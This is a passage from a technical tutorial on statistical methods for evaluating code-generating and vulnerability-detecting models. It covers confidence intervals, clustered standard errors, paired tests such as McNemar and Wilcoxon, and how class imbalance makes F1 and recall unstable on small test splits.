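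The Wilson interval has no prior to match, so its good results are stronger evidence. Other researchers have found much the same. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 observations, and Agresti–Coull above that for its simplicity. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) reports Wilson coverage mostly within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, with a low of 89% for a true rate of 95% on 11 items. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran new simulations for evaluations with fewer than 100 items, found that bootstrap comparisons are often inaccurate on small samples, and warned against bootstrap intervals. Arawjo's software will not calculate any statistics for fewer than 15 items.

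Wang accepts that the normal approximation works poorly below a few hundred questions, but replies that at 100 questions the errors "are only significant in the tails". "The tails" probably means extreme results, which determine whether a 99% interval or a very small p-value can be trusted. Wang makes this claim in a single sentence in a list of limitations, and did not simulate coverage. The paper's simulations check how accurately its formulas estimate variances.

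Wang reasonably argues that the error is small. Bowyer and colleagues note that an interval with 92.5% coverage would use a multiplier of 1.78 instead of 1.96, so the Wald interval at 100 problems performs like one about a tenth shorter. Few decisions about a model that scores 60% depend on that difference. But errors in the tails still matter, because people use intervals and p-values to judge whether a result is extreme. An interval that misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5% produces 50% more false alarms. The gap between intended and actual coverage grows at stricter levels. In Brown and colleagues' calculations, the 99% Wald interval for 20 observations has an average coverage of 88.3%.

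The choice of interval can change a decision when the score is close to 0% or 100%. Suppose a company will adopt a model only if the entire interval for its pass rate is above 95%. A model that passes 161 of 164 problems qualifies under the Wald interval, which starts at 96.1%, but fails under the other three, which all start just below 95%. Scores this high are common on older benchmarks. Even a small Gemini model averaged 93.4% on HumanEval in Ortin's repeated runs. *LatentMD* (2026), a benchmark of formatting errors in model-written text, reports Wilson intervals because rates near 0% and 100% are common in its data.

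The choice also matters when there are very few cases. CodeBERT caught six of the seven vulnerable functions in the VLC test split. The Wald interval for that recall runs from 60% to 112% and the Wilson interval from 49% to 97%. (F1 isn't a simple pass rate, so it needs other methods.)

There is little reason to keep using the Wald interval for a single score. The Wilson interval takes one line of code in standard software, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002) showed in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions* that it is typically shorter than the Wald interval unless the true rate is near 0 or 1. Reporting either interval would improve on common practice. Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics.

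### Problems that come in groups

All these intervals assume that problems are independent, meaning that for a given overall pass rate, a model's result on one problem doesn't help predict its result on another. This assumption often fails for code. In SWE-bench Verified, for example, a model familiar with Django's code probably has an advantage on every Django issue. Statisticians call such a group of related problems a cluster. Clustering can distort an interval much more than the choice between Wald and Wilson.

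The clustered standard error corrects for this. For each problem, take its score (1 or 0) minus the overall score. Add up these deviations within each cluster, square each cluster's total, add the squares, take the square root and divide by n:

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √(sum over clusters of (total deviation in the cluster)²)

Multiplying out the squares shows what has changed. Each deviation times itself gives the ordinary variance, and the products of different problems in the same cluster are the correction. Miller writes it in that form:

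√(SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄))

Here SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on problem i of cluster c, and s̄ is the overall score. If problems in the same cluster tend to pass or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows.

If a model passes 50 of 100 problems, ten from each of ten repositories, the ordinary standard error is five points. The clustered standard error depends on how the passes are spread across repositories. If the model passes every problem in five repositories and none in the other five, each repository's deviations from the 50% average add up to +5 or −5. The squares of these ten sums total 250, so the clustered standard error is √250/100, or 15.8 points. This is the same as for ten coin tosses, because all the problems in a repository have the same result. If the model instead passes seven out of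 ten problems in half the repositories and three out of ten in the rest, the clustered standard error is 6.3 points.

Miller compared the two standard errors for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary error | Clustered error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM (mathematics in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
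| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Precision depends on the square of the standard error, so a ratio of 3.05 means that DROP's 9,622 questions give only as much precision as about 1,000 independent ones. The ratios differ because clusters vary in size and in how similar the results within them are. For clusters of equal size m, with a correlation of ρ between results in the same cluster, the standard error grows by a factor of about √(1 + (m − 1)ρ).

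None of Miller's tests involves code, but the formula gives an idea of the risk. If SWE-bench Verified's 500 issues were spread evenly over its 12 projects, a correlation of just 0.1 within projects would more than double the standard error.

A claim about open-source Python projects in general needs that correction, but a claim about only the issues in these 12 projects doesn't.

With so few clusters, the correction becomes unreliable. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks in which each cluster's pass rate varied around the model's overall rate. On small benchmarks, the clustered standard error still gave intervals with too little coverage. A Bayesian model that estimated the variation between clusters had about the right coverage, although it again had the advantage of assuming the same kind of variation that the researchers simulated. For a benchmark with a dozen projects, an evaluator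 should treat a clustered interval as a lower bound on the uncertainty and also publish each project's score.

### Many tests of one program

Clustering is most severe in pseudoreplication, where researchers count many measurements of one thing as measurements of many things.

In *Evaluating LLM-Based 0-to-1 Software Generation in End-to-End CLI Tool Scenarios*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write 94 command-line tools. For each one, the agent got an empty folder and a description of an existing tool, and the researchers compared its program's behaviour with the original's. They ran 50 tests for every command pattern (a command with a particular combination of options). Seven models wrote every tool twice, once with each of two scaffolds.

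Hu and colleagues say that one generated program yields "hundreds of independent test instances", so each model's score is based on tens of thousands of test executions. They used McNemar's test to compare pairs of models item by item on pass-or-fail outcomes, and also calculated bootstrap intervals. They report that the ranking of the top models is statistically significant, and conclude that it doesn't come from noise in the single runs.

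The tests are not independent, because all the tests of one tool run the same program. In 23.3% of runs the program could not be installed, so it scored zero on every test under the benchmark's rules. One missing dependency could therefore produce hundreds of failures. Other programs installed but crashed whenever the researchers ran them.

The published averages allow a rough calculation of how much this matters. On average, the models passed 29.6% of tests by the study's main measure. If there were 300 tests for each of the 94 tools, or 28,200 in total, and their results were independent, the standard error of a model's score with one scaffold would be 0.3 points. If every program instead passed either all its tests or none, the standard error would be that of 94 pass-or-fail results, 4.7 points. If all the programs that installed passed the same share of their tests, the failed installations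 alone would still produce a standard error of 1.7 points. So the real figure for a typical model is probably between 1.7 and 4.7 points, or 6 to 17 times the figure for independent tests.

An analysis by tool might well confirm the gap between Kimi-k2.5 and MiniMax-M2.5, which scored 43.8% and 34.6% averaged over both scaffolds. GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.5-plus all scored between 29.8% and 30.9%. 94 tools are almost certainly too few to separate these three, though tens of thousands of independent tests could have done so. Hu and colleagues describe them as a middle tier and don't claim to separate them.

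With 50 tests per command pattern, the researchers know quite precisely how well each program works. But they have only one program per tool from each model and scaffold, so they can't tell how well the same model's next program would work. More tests of the same program wouldn't reduce run noise, which could still explain a gap.

An evaluator can find the independent unit by asking what someone would have to collect to repeat the study on new material. Here, that would be new tools and a program from each model for each tool. HumanEval avoids this difficulty by scoring each problem as all or nothing. Each problem gives one result, however many unit tests it has, so n is 164.

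Scores with partial credit can still have a correct confidence interval if each unit contributes one number. Miller's general formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the units' scores divided by √n, works for fractions as well as for zeros and ones. Hu and colleagues already score each tool before averaging, so they could apply this formula to those scores with n = 94, or bootstrap whole tools instead of single tests.

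## Comparing two models on the same problems

Suppose model A passes 140 of HumanEval's 164 problems in one run and model B passes 135. Their scores are 85.4% and 82.3%, with Wilson intervals of 79.1% to 90.0% and 75.8% to 87.4%. A's lead may be only noise, but the overlap between these intervals is a poor way to decide whether it is.

### Why overlapping error bars mislead

Suppose each score has a standard error of s. The 95% error bars extend 1.96s either side of each score, so they separate only when the gap exceeds 3.92s. But two independent scores rarely both err by that much in opposite directions. The standard error of their difference is √(s² + s²), or 1.41s, so a gap of 1.96 × 1.41s = 2.77s is enough for a p-value of 5%. Waiting for the bars to separate requires a gap 41% larger, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.6%.

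If two models' ordinary 95% error bars don't overlap, the difference between their scores is significant at the 5% level, because the standard error of a difference can't exceed the sum of the two standard errors. If the bars do overlap, the difference may or may not be significant.

Error bars on separate scores also don't account for both models having attempted the same problems. Suppose a third model, C, passes 129 of the 164 problems. Its interval runs from 71.8% to 84.2% and overlaps A's by about five percentage points. But if A passes 12 problems that C fails, and C passes only one that A fails, the p-value for the difference is 0.003.

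### The variance of a difference

For each problem, take each model's result (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) minus that model's average, and call these deviations a and b. The squared deviation of the difference is (a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab. Averaging over all problems gives the paired variance:

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is the average of ab. It is positive when the models tend to pass and fail the same problems. For pass-or-fail results, it equals the share of problems that both models pass, minus the product of their scores.

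In the example, A and B both pass 128 problems, or 78.0%. If their results were unrelated, they would both pass about 70.3%, so the covariance is 0.078. The variances of A and B, 0.125 and 0.146, add up to 0.270. Subtracting twice the covariance leaves 0.115. Dividing by 164 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 2.6 points for the difference. An unpaired comparison leaves out the covariance and gives 4.1 points. The 95% interval for A's lead is −2.1 to 8.2 points when paired and −4.9 to 11.0 when unpaired.

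The covariance comes entirely from shared difficulty. Miller calls the gain in precision "free" because it requires no extra problems or runs. In Miller's example, two models' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, and pairing reduces the variance of their difference by a third.

An evaluator can also calculate the paired standard error from the two separate ones, if someone has published the correlation r between the models' results:

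SE(A − B) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

Miller therefore asks for technical reports to include the correlation. The two scores alone don't reveal it.

Pairing is valid only if both models faced the same problem. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) describes a planned experiment that would not have met this condition. One system would have received a modified copy of each code repository and the other the original, under the same task label. A difference in results could then have come from the repository instead of the system. The software versions, time limits, tools and tests also have to match.

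### Testing with discordant problems

On any one problem, the difference between A and B can only be +1, 0 or −1. In the example it is +1 on 12 problems, −1 on seven and 0 on the other 145. The 19 discordant problems produce A's whole lead of five. If b is the number that only A passes and c the number that only B passes, the paired variance becomes

Var(A − B) = (b + c)/N − ((b − c)/N)²

The McNemar test uses only the discordant problems. If the two models have the same true pass rate, a new problem is as likely to be one that only A passes as one that only B passes. Each discordant problem is then like a fair coin toss. The exact version of the test has four steps:

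1. Count the problems that only A passes (12) and the problems that only B passes (7).
2. Add them to get the number of tosses, n = 19.
3. Calculate the probability that a fair coin gives at least as many heads as the larger count. For 12 or more heads in 19 tosses, this is (C(19,12) + C(19,13) + … + C(19,19)) / 2¹⁹ = 94,184 / 524,288 = 0.18, where C(19,k) is the number of ways to choose k tosses out of 19.
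4. Double it, because a lead for B of the same size would have been just as surprising. The p-value is 0.36.

So two equally good models that disagreed on 19 problems would show a gap of five or more about 36% of the time.

This p-value depends on the two discordant counts (the number of problems only A passed and the number only B passed), which can't be worked out from the models' totals. If B had passed no problem that A failed, the split would have been 5–0 and the p-value 0.06. If the models had never failed the same problem, the split would have been 29–24 and the p-value about 0.58. A passes 140 problems and B passes 135 in all three cases, so evaluators need to publish results for each problem, or at least the two discordant counts.

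A lead of fewer than six problems can never be significant at the 5% level in the exact two-sided test. If the models disagree on five problems and one model solves all five, the p-value is the probability of getting all heads or all tails in five fair coin tosses, which is 2/32, or 0.0625. A 6–0 split gives 0.031. If the models also disagree on other problems that cancel out, the p-value for the same lead is larger. Six problems are 1.2 points on SWE-bench Verified's 500, 3.7 points on HumanEval's 164 and 9.1 points on a set of 66, the size of Terminal-Bench 4.0.

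The more often two models disagree, the larger the lead has to be:

| Discordant problems | Closest split with p below 0.05 | Lead needed | Lead in points on 164 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | – | – |
| 6 | 6–0 | 6 | 3.7 |
| 9 | 8–1 | 7 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 10–2 | 8 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 15–5 | 10 | 6.1 |
| 30 | 21–9 | 12 | 7.3 |
| 50 | 33–17 | 16 | 9.8 |

Because of this floor on the p-value, some test sets are too small to show a significant difference, whatever the results. The Pidgin test split has only five vulnerable functions, so if recall is the measure, a detector that catches all five isn't significantly better at the 5% level than one that catches none. CodeBERT's lead of two functions on the VLC split must have come from disagreements that went 2–0 or 3–1 in its favor, so the p-value is at least 0.5.

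The exact test is also stricter than its stated threshold because counts are whole numbers. With 19 discordant problems, a 14–5 split gives a p-value of 0.064 and a 15–4 split gives 0.019, so a 5% threshold is effectively 1.9%. A common approximation divides the lead by the square root of the number of discordant problems and compares the result with a normal distribution. For a 12–7 split, that is 5/√19 = 1.15, which gives a p-value of 0.25 instead of the exact test's 0.36. This approximation, the bootstrap and the exact test (which Wang calls the sign test) still differ noticeably with 19 discordant problems, but Wang shows that they agree when many problems are discordant.

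The McNemar test assumes that the problems are independent. If they come in groups, such as several issues from one project, an evaluator can apply the clustered standard error to the differences between the models instead of to their scores. If the models have similar strengths, the differences may be less clustered than the scores, because a project that is hard for both models lowers both scores without changing the gap.

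### Scores that are not simply pass or fail

The McNemar test needs one pass or fail result per model on each problem, but many evaluations produce averages over several runs, partial credit, or measures like F1 that aren't averages over problems.

The paired bootstrap can handle all of these. It resamples problems as the ordinary bootstrap does, but keeps both models' results together for each problem drawn and recalculates the difference between the models each time. The middle 95% of those differences is the interval, which runs from roughly −2 to 8 points in the 12–7 example. Jarmak recommends the method for F1 because it recalculates the whole score for each resample.

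The bootstrap is too lenient when few problems are discordant. Suppose A passes four problems that B fails, and B passes none that A fails. No resample can favour B, and only 1.7% of resamples will contain none of the four problems. The 95% interval therefore excludes zero, so an evaluator would report a significant lead, even though the exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness when they simulated two models with correlated results. On small benchmarks, paired intervals from both the bootstrap and the normal approximation missed the true difference too often. A Bayesian paired interval did much better, partly because it assumed the same kind of correlation as the simulation.

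The sign-flip permutation test assumes that the models are interchangeable, so swapping their results on any problem would make no difference. The evaluator swaps the results on a random selection of about half the problems, which reverses the sign of those differences, and recalculates the average difference. The p-value is the share of these shuffles in which the gap is at least as large as the observed one, in either direction. With pass-or-fail results, this is the exact McNemar test, because randomly swapping the results on a discordant problem is the same as tossing a coin to decide which model passed. The test works equally well for fractional scores. It can also handle F1 if the evaluator swaps the models' labels for whole items and recalculates F1 each time. A similar floor applies to averages. If the models' scores differ on only five problems, the p-value can't be below 0.0625.

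The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces the differences with their ranks by size, ignoring sign. Suppose two models attempt each problem three times, and their average scores differ on six problems, by +1, +⅔, +⅔, +⅓, −⅓ and −⅓. The three smallest differences share rank 2, the next two share rank 4.5, and the largest gets rank 6. The positive differences' ranks add up to 17 and the negative ones' to 4. Of the 64 possible patterns of signs, 14 give sums at least this far apart, so the p-value is 0.22. The sign-flip test on the averages gives 0.28.

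The Wilcoxon test uses ranks, which limit the influence of a few very large differences. This helps when partial credit produces outliers. But the test doesn't compare the average scores that benchmarks report. A model that does slightly better on most problems and much worse on a few could have the higher rank sum despite a lower average score.

In *MINDFORGE*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) trained an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, on about a thousand recorded sessions in which a stronger model wrote programs from scratch. They compared the new model with the original in nine evaluation settings. In one, which asks for a complete code library without showing its tests, the new model gained 4.56 points on 104 tasks, with a bootstrap interval of 0.21 to 8.91. This interval only just excludes zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04 for the average. The Wilcoxon p-value is 0.004, even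 after a correction for making nine comparisons. The results therefore give strong evidence that the new model tends to do better on a task, but only moderate evidence that its average score is higher.

A paired t-test on the averages is another option when there are enough tasks and their differences are roughly normally distributed. It divides the average difference by its standard error, and uses a multiplier larger than 1.96 when there are few tasks. Jarmak used it after one setup of a coding agent led another by 0.054 in a single run. Over three runs of each setup on the same five tasks, the lead shrank to 0.0035, with an interval of −0.0005 to 0.0074. One task's advantage of 0.3 in the first run disappeared in the repeats. With five tasks, a sign-flip or Wilcoxon test can't give a p-value below 0.0625, so only a test that assumes a distribution could have given one below 0.05.

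| Results available for each problem | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| one pass or fail per model | exact McNemar test | strict when few problems are discordant |
| averages over runs, or partial credit | sign-flip test on the averages | can't reach 5% if fewer than six problems differ |
| partial credit with extreme differences | Wilcoxon test | tests ranks, not the average score |
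| labels that feed into F1 or a similar measure | paired bootstrap, or swapping labels | the bootstrap is lenient on small samples |

An evaluator who runs each model several times has to average each model's results on each problem before running the statistical test. Three runs of each model on 164 problems give 164 paired differences, not 492.

### How large a gap needs to be

Wang worked out how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, for models that solve about half the problems:

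| Method | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 12 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over many runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over many runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

These are rounded figures for typical pairs of models. Pairing or averaging alone reduces the required gap by a third, but doing both reduces it by two thirds or more, because pairing removes most of the noise from the choice of problems and averaging removes run noise.

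The third row follows from a more general pattern. Across many benchmarks and pairs of models, Wang found that the paired variance for single runs is close to the ordinary variance of one model's score:

Var(A − B) ≈ p(1 − p), so SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p)/N)

Here p is the pass rate of one of the two models, which should have similar scores. An unpaired comparison would have twice this variance. In the example, the rule gives a standard error of 2.8 points for A's lead, close to the 2.6 calculated from the discordant problems.

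Wang explains the pattern with a simple model of difficulty. Suppose that each problem has a chance u of being solved, the same for both models, and that u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution. This distribution puts most problems near 0 or 1, so models nearly always pass them or nearly always fail them. Its average is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/2. The two models make independent attempts, so they disagree on a problem with probability 2u(1 − u). The average of u(1 − u) is the average of u minus the average of u²:

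p − (p² + p(1 − p)/2) = p(1 − p)/2

Doubling this gives p(1 − p). Problem difficulty differs somewhat between real models, which adds some noise, but Wang found that the formula still fits well.

The rule is useful because most published tables give only totals. A reader can calculate √(p(1 − p)/N) from the better model's score and see whether the gap is more than about twice that. For two models near 50% on SWE-bench Verified, the standard error is 2.2 points, so the gap needs to be more than about 4.4 points. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Claude Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by 6.6 points, and the rule gives a standard error of 5.9 points for one attempt per problem. The published scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems, so they must average several attempts, and the true standard error is probably smaller.

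*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) is a more informative case. It tested ten models on 1,006 competition problems in the Rust programming language, including tasks that require a formal proof that the code is correct. A cheaper version uses 300 of the problems, matched to the full set by source, difficulty and proof length. In one task, models write code from a description and a formal specification. Claude Opus 4.7 leads GPT-5.5 on this task by 83.33% to 82.67% on the 300 problems, but trails by 80.62% to 84.49% on the full set.

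The lead on the smaller set is two problems, which is below the floor of six, so it could not have been significant whatever the individual results were. On the full set, GPT-5.5 leads by 39 problems, or 3.9 points. The rule gives a standard error of 1.1 points, so this lead is about 3.4 standard errors from zero. The smaller set is part of the full set, and GPT-5.5 leads by 41 on the remaining 706 problems. This is strong evidence that GPT-5.5 is better at this kind of task, and the reversal on the smaller set gives little reason to doubt it.

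The same benchmark also provides a check on the rule. On writing proofs for given code, GPT-5.5 solved 139 problems and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 130, and the exact McNemar test gave a p-value of 0.45. A lead of nine with that p-value implies about 110 discordant problems, compared with the 120 that the rule predicts.

Wang lists several exceptions. When models are guessing on multiple-choice questions, their results are less related and the noise is closer to that of an unpaired comparison. Two versions of one system on SWE-bench Verified are another exception, because one applies a fixed filter to the other's output instead of generating a new answer. By the same reasoning, the rule may be unreliable for finished classifiers, whose labels don't vary between runs. Two detectors with nearly identical training might disagree on very few functions, and then the rule would overstate the noise.

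The rule can't replace the discordant counts when a decision depends on a close call. Readers who have only the totals can also use an unpaired interval, which is usually too wide but doesn't rely on a pattern from other models. For small benchmarks, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version, which draws many values from each model's posterior distribution and takes the middle 95% of the differences. For 140 and 135 passes, this gives an interval of about −5 to 11 points.

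### How often researchers test differences

There seems to be no recent count of how many papers on code models test the differences they report. The closest figure comes from a survey that Arawjo cites, in which 16% of papers reported any statistics. That is a lower bar than testing a difference, and the survey isn't limited to code. Ortin writes that many researchers and practitioners who evaluate coding models still rely on a single output, an average, or the best of several runs, but gives no numbers. Miller describes an industry habit of putting the highest score in bold, often without a test.

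Some recent papers do much better. Xie and colleagues publish intervals for all ten models on six tasks, and exact McNemar tests for four selected pairs. They warn that failing to detect a difference does not mean two models are equivalent, and that they did not adjust the p-values for multiple comparisons.

Chen, Chang and colleagues use the exact McNemar test for benchmarks with one run and pass-or-fail results, and the Wilcoxon test for partial credit or three-run averages. On 113 long software tasks, the retrained model passed 18 that the original failed and failed two that the original passed, which gives a McNemar p-value of 0.0004. They also report a paired bootstrap interval for every gain and adjust all nine p-values together.

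These tests compare two finished models, not two training methods, because the retrained model came from a single training run. Jarmak cites an experiment by Reimers and Gurevych that compared single scores from two trained versions of the same system. Up to 26% of comparisons produced a p-value below 5%. These results correctly indicated a difference between the trained versions, even though the training method was the same.

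*Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a re-evaluation of techniques for improving generated code, counts a difference as significant if it exceeds half the width of a 95% paired bootstrap interval. These half-widths are smallest on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with more tests, and largest on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition problems. Small differences therefore reach significance most easily on HumanEval+. However, the models are also more likely to have seen HumanEval+ problems in training, and a small standard error does not show whether a benchmark measures the right thing.

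### Why the interval should come first

Many statisticians object to p-value thresholds because a threshold turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. People read a p-value of 0.06 as "no difference" and one of 0.04 as a discovery, though the evidence is almost the same. Hu and colleagues write that their p-values below 0.05 prove real differences in coding ability. A p-value can't prove that, because even with independent data and no real difference, 5% of tests would give a p-value below 0.05.

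A small p-value is also little evidence that a difference is large. Wang imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly. With enough repeated answers, even this small difference becomes statistically significant. But if each model gave its most common answer instead of a single random one, both would get every question right.

Reporting the interval for the difference avoids most of these problems. A p-value of 0.36 for the 12–7 split means only that the lead could easily be chance. The interval of −2.1 to 8.2 points also shows that A could be slightly worse than B or substantially better, so the data hardly support a claim that the models are equally good. Ortin asks for intervals and effect sizes (measures of how large a difference is) alongside p-values. Miller suggests a table that gives each difference with its standard error,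 interval and correlation.

Miller's table gives invented results for two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, whose ranking reverses between benchmarks. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on a mathematics benchmark but trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics test. The paired intervals for Galleon's lead are 1.2 to 3.8 points on the mathematics benchmark, −7.2 to 1.0 on HumanEval and −6.1 to 0.7 on the multilingual test. Dreadnought wins on more benchmarks, but the only clear difference favours Galleon. The other two results could be chance, although they are also consistent with a substantial lead for Dreadnought.

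Bowyer and colleagues point out that a 95% interval excludes zero exactly when the matching test gives a p-value below 5%, and that both fail on small samples for the same reasons. A reader who only checks whether the interval includes zero therefore learns nothing more than whether that p-value is below 5%. An interval from the normal approximation can also mislead where the exact test would not. For a 5–0 split on 164 problems, the interval runs from 0.4 to 5.7 points and so excludes zero, although the exact p-value is above 5%.

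One remedy is to build the interval from the discordant problems. In the 12–7 split, A wins 12 of 19, and the Clopper–Pearson interval for that share is 38% to 84%. The interval includes 50%, an equal share, which agrees with the exact test. If the number of discordant problems stays at 19, the interval corresponds to a lead for A of −2.7 to 7.8 points. Most readers want to know how likely it is that A is truly better. If every possible share was equally plausible beforehand, a Bayesian calculation puts that probability at 87%. That makes A a reasonable choice when the two models cost the same, but it is weak support for announcing that A is better.

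The interval is most useful when the evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would matter. Jarmak recommends writing down the smallest gap that would change the decision before running the evaluation, and giving no verdict if the data can't resolve a gap of that size. Suppose a company would switch to A only for a gain of at least three points. An interval of −2.1 to 8.2 includes values well below and well above three, so the company can't tell whether to switch. In the main evaluation by Chen, Chang and colleagues, which used 200 tasks, the interval for the retrained model's gain was 8.3 to 14.7 points. That whole interval is above three, so the same company could conclude that the gain was large enough for tasks of that kind.

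## Class imbalance and metrics that swing

The ranking of two models can also reverse when only the metric changes. Guo and colleagues compared CodeBERT with GraphCodeBERT on nine datasets, including one from LibTIFF, a library for handling image files. On the LibTIFF test split of 126 functions, CodeBERT has a higher F1 than GraphCodeBERT (53.3 to 50.0) but lower accuracy (88.9% to 92.1%). Both metrics were calculated from the same predictions.

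### The four counts behind every metric

A detector that labels functions as vulnerable or secure can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways. A true positive (TP) is a vulnerable function that it flags, and a false negative (FN) is a vulnerable function that it misses. A false positive (FP), or false alarm, is a secure function that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a secure function that it clears. The table of these four counts is the confusion matrix. For LibTIFF it looks like this:

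| | TP | FN | FP | TN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 8 | 7 | 7 | 104 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 5 | 10 | 0 | 111 |

All the usual metrics are functions of these counts:

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FN + FP + TN)
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall = TP / (TP + FN)
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

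The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the predicted and true labels, coded as 1 for vulnerable and 0 for secure. It is 1 for a perfect detector, 0 on average for one that flags at random, and −1 for one that is always wrong. On LibTIFF, it is 0.47 for CodeBERT and 0.55 for GraphCodeBERT. GraphCodeBERT also has the higher accuracy, but CodeBERT has the higher F1.

Guo and colleagues published percentages, not counts, but the counts are easy to recover when the numbers are small:

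1. The two recalls on LibTIFF are 53.33% and 33.33%, or 8/15 and 5/15, so the split has 15 vulnerable functions. (It could in principle have 30, but that would be almost a third of the dataset's 96.)
2. CodeBERT's precision is also 53.33%, so its eight correct flags were among 15 in total, which leaves seven false alarms.
3. It flagged 6.31% of the secure functions, and seven is 6.31% of 111.
4. That makes 126 functions altogether, and 112 correct labels out of 126 gives the published accuracy of 88.89%.

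The same steps work for the other eight datasets.

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions in the test split | CodeBERT: caught / false alarms | GraphCodeBERT: caught / false alarms | F1, CodeBERT | F1, GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pidgin | 5 | 3 / 0 | 3 / 0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| VLC | 7 | 6 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 92.3 | 72.7 |
| LibPNG | 8 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 0 | 66.7 | 76.9 |
| Asterisk | 9 | 4 / 1 | 4 / 0 | 57.1 | 61.5 |
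| LibTIFF | 15 | 8 / 7 | 5 / 0 | 53.3 | 50.0 |
| FFmpeg (smaller set) | 33 | 12 / 1 | 17 / 7 | 52.2 | 59.6 |
| FFmpeg (larger set) | 748 | 465 / 352 | 560 / 443 | 59.4 | 64.0 |
| QEMU | 1,123 | 460 / 277 | 595 / 384 | 49.5 | 56.6 |
| CodeXGLUE | 1,255 | 401 / 198 | 731 / 492 | 43.3 | 59.0 |

CodeXGLUE combines the functions of the larger FFmpeg set with those of QEMU, so the last three rows are not independent evidence. Guo and colleagues describe a split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. The counts for CodeXGLUE match this, but the test splits of the other eight datasets are near 15%. With a 10% split, VLC would have had only four vulnerable functions to test on.

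With the counts in hand it is possible to ask which of the differences on LibTIFF the data support. CodeBERT caught three more of the 15 vulnerable functions. Even if the detectors disagreed on no other vulnerable function, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25. Among the secure functions the split is seven false alarms against none, and the p-value is 0.016. So there is fair evidence that this CodeBERT raises more false alarms than this GraphCodeBERT, and very little that it catches more flaws. (It would be fairer still to discount 0.016 a bit, since it is one of many comparisons anyone could make in this table.)

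On LibTIFF, CodeBERT flagged 15 functions and GraphCodeBERT flagged five. That difference has a p-value below 0.05 no matter how much the two sets of flagged functions overlap. The detectors differ most clearly on this project in how often they flag a function.

### Why the number of positives sets the precision

The VLC test split has about 924 functions, which sounds like plenty. But recall depends only on the vulnerable ones. With P vulnerable functions and a true recall of r, its standard error is

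√(r(1 − r)/P)

and the 917 secure functions don't appear in it. The Wilson interval for recall is 49% to 97% for CodeBERT and 25% to 84% for GraphCodeBERT.

The sample size for precision is the number of functions the detector flags. CodeBERT has 100% precision on VLC, but it flagged only six functions, and the Wilson interval for six out of six extends down to 61%.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* includes a table for planning test-set size. Estimating a recall of about 90% to within five percentage points takes about 145 positive cases. At VLC's rate of one vulnerable function in 143, an evaluator would have to label nearly 21,000 functions for the test split alone, more than three times as many as the whole dataset contains.

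F1 has the same weakness, because its formula doesn't include true negatives either. Adding ten thousand secure functions, all correctly cleared, would neither change F1 nor make it more certain. With seven vulnerable functions and no false alarms, F1 can only be 0, 25.0, 44.4, 60.0, 72.7, 83.3, 92.3 or 100. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT are two values apart in that list. A single false alarm would have lowered CodeBERT's F1 from 92.3 to 85.7. On Asterisk, GraphCodeBERT's whole lead of 4.4 points comes from one false alarm among more than 2,500 secure functions.

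Accuracy looks far steadier on these datasets because so few examples should be flagged. A detector that never flags anything would be 99.2% accurate on VLC, and the two real detectors score 99.9% and 99.7%. Guo and colleagues make this point and reasonably recommend precision, recall and F1 instead, but changing the metric doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the measurement.

Their further experiments show how unreliable the VLC result is. They tried seven remedies for imbalance, one of which adds copies of vulnerable functions with the local variables renamed. When they trained both models on the enlarged data, CodeBERT scored 72.7 on VLC and GraphCodeBERT scored 92.3, exactly swapping their original scores. With three other remedies, which change how training weights errors, CodeBERT caught none of the seven vulnerable functions.

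Guo and colleagues trained every version with a single seed, 123456, so we can't separate the effect of a remedy from retraining noise. Renaming variables may help one model and hurt the other, but the same swap might have happened with the original data and a different seed.

### How the flag rate moves F1

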